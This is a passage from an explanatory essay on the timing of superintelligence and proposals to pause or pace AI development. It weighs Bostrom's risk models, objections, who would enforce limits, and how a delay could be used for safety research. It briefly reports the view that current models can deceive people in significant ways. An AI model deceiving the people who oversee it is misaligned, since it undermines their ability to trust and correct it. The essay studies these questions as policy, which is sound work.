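This holds for any chance of catastrophe below 97%. Bostrom uses the result to introduce more complicated models and doesn't treat 97% as an acceptable level of risk. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only doubled people's remaining years, the limit would fall to 50%.

The model also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which is not the choice Amodei proposes. During a one-year wait, people alive today have about a 0.75% chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, waiting a year raises their average life expectancy in this simple model as long as it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A year of good safety research could easily achieve that, but a pause in which nobody learned anything would not. In Bostrom's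 fuller models, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not claim that his approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is morally correct, and readers objected that people would quote the paper's conclusion without its assumptions. The paper's largest omission is everyone who might live in the future. A year's delay would do them little harm, while extinction would prevent them from ever living, so counting them makes even a small reduction in risk worth a long wait.

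However, a long delay has dangers that remain even if this reply is right. McAleese points out that superintelligence might help people avoid other threats to survival, such as engineered diseases. In a hypothetical example, if those threats carry a 0.1% risk each year and a year of safety work lowers the danger from AI from 20% to 19%, the delay reduces the total danger. After the easiest safety research is done, another year might lower the danger from AI by only 0.05 percentage points, and further delay would then increase the total danger.

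### Who would control the limits

Whoever enforces a limit on AI development gains power over everyone who wants to build AI. In June 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, claimed that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang said developers should work in the open to make AI safe. A slowdown would make Nvidia's chips less valuable, but that doesn't make his worry wrong. A slowdown agreed by the leading companies could also protect them from newer competitors, especially if the rules were expensive to follow.

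The MIRI draft raises the same worry about governments. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the coalition could restrict research and inspect computing facilities. Scher and colleagues admit this creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. Their comparison is plausible because a country or company that won the race could become far more powerful than any inspector. Still, a monitoring system can outlast the danger that justified it. Rules that cover only very large training runs, with independent courts and a fixed renewal date, would limit this risk better than a general power over AI research.

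### Making use of the time

Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because he didn't think people could have used the time well. Models at the time couldn't act independently or deceive people in any significant way, and studying them to make later systems safe seemed to him like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, so extra time is now more useful.

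The four pacing options that the AI Futures Project lists would use that time very differently. Gan describes them with the group's example numbers:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** At least 70% of computing power goes to customers and 25% to published safety research.
- **Older models for research.** Companies do AI research only with models that are at least nine months old.
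- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors hold each company to a 1% existential risk per month.

Taken literally, the temporary pause would leave no computing power for safety research, so people might know little more about the next model when the pause ended. The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of computing power for capability research. If a company had been using 50% for it, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, capability research would slow to about a third of its former speed. Safety research would get 25% of computing power, compared with 5% in Gan's example. A regulator would have to check how companies classified their work, since they could relabel capability research as safety research.

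A delay reduces the danger only if the protection gained from what people learn or build during it outweighs the risk from existing models and other threats in the extra months. Progress on alignment, better security against theft, and a working way to shut systems down would all count. Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if he is not satisfied with its progress by January. To judge that decision, outsiders would need to know what the 100 reassigned employees had achieved and which dangers their work had reduced.
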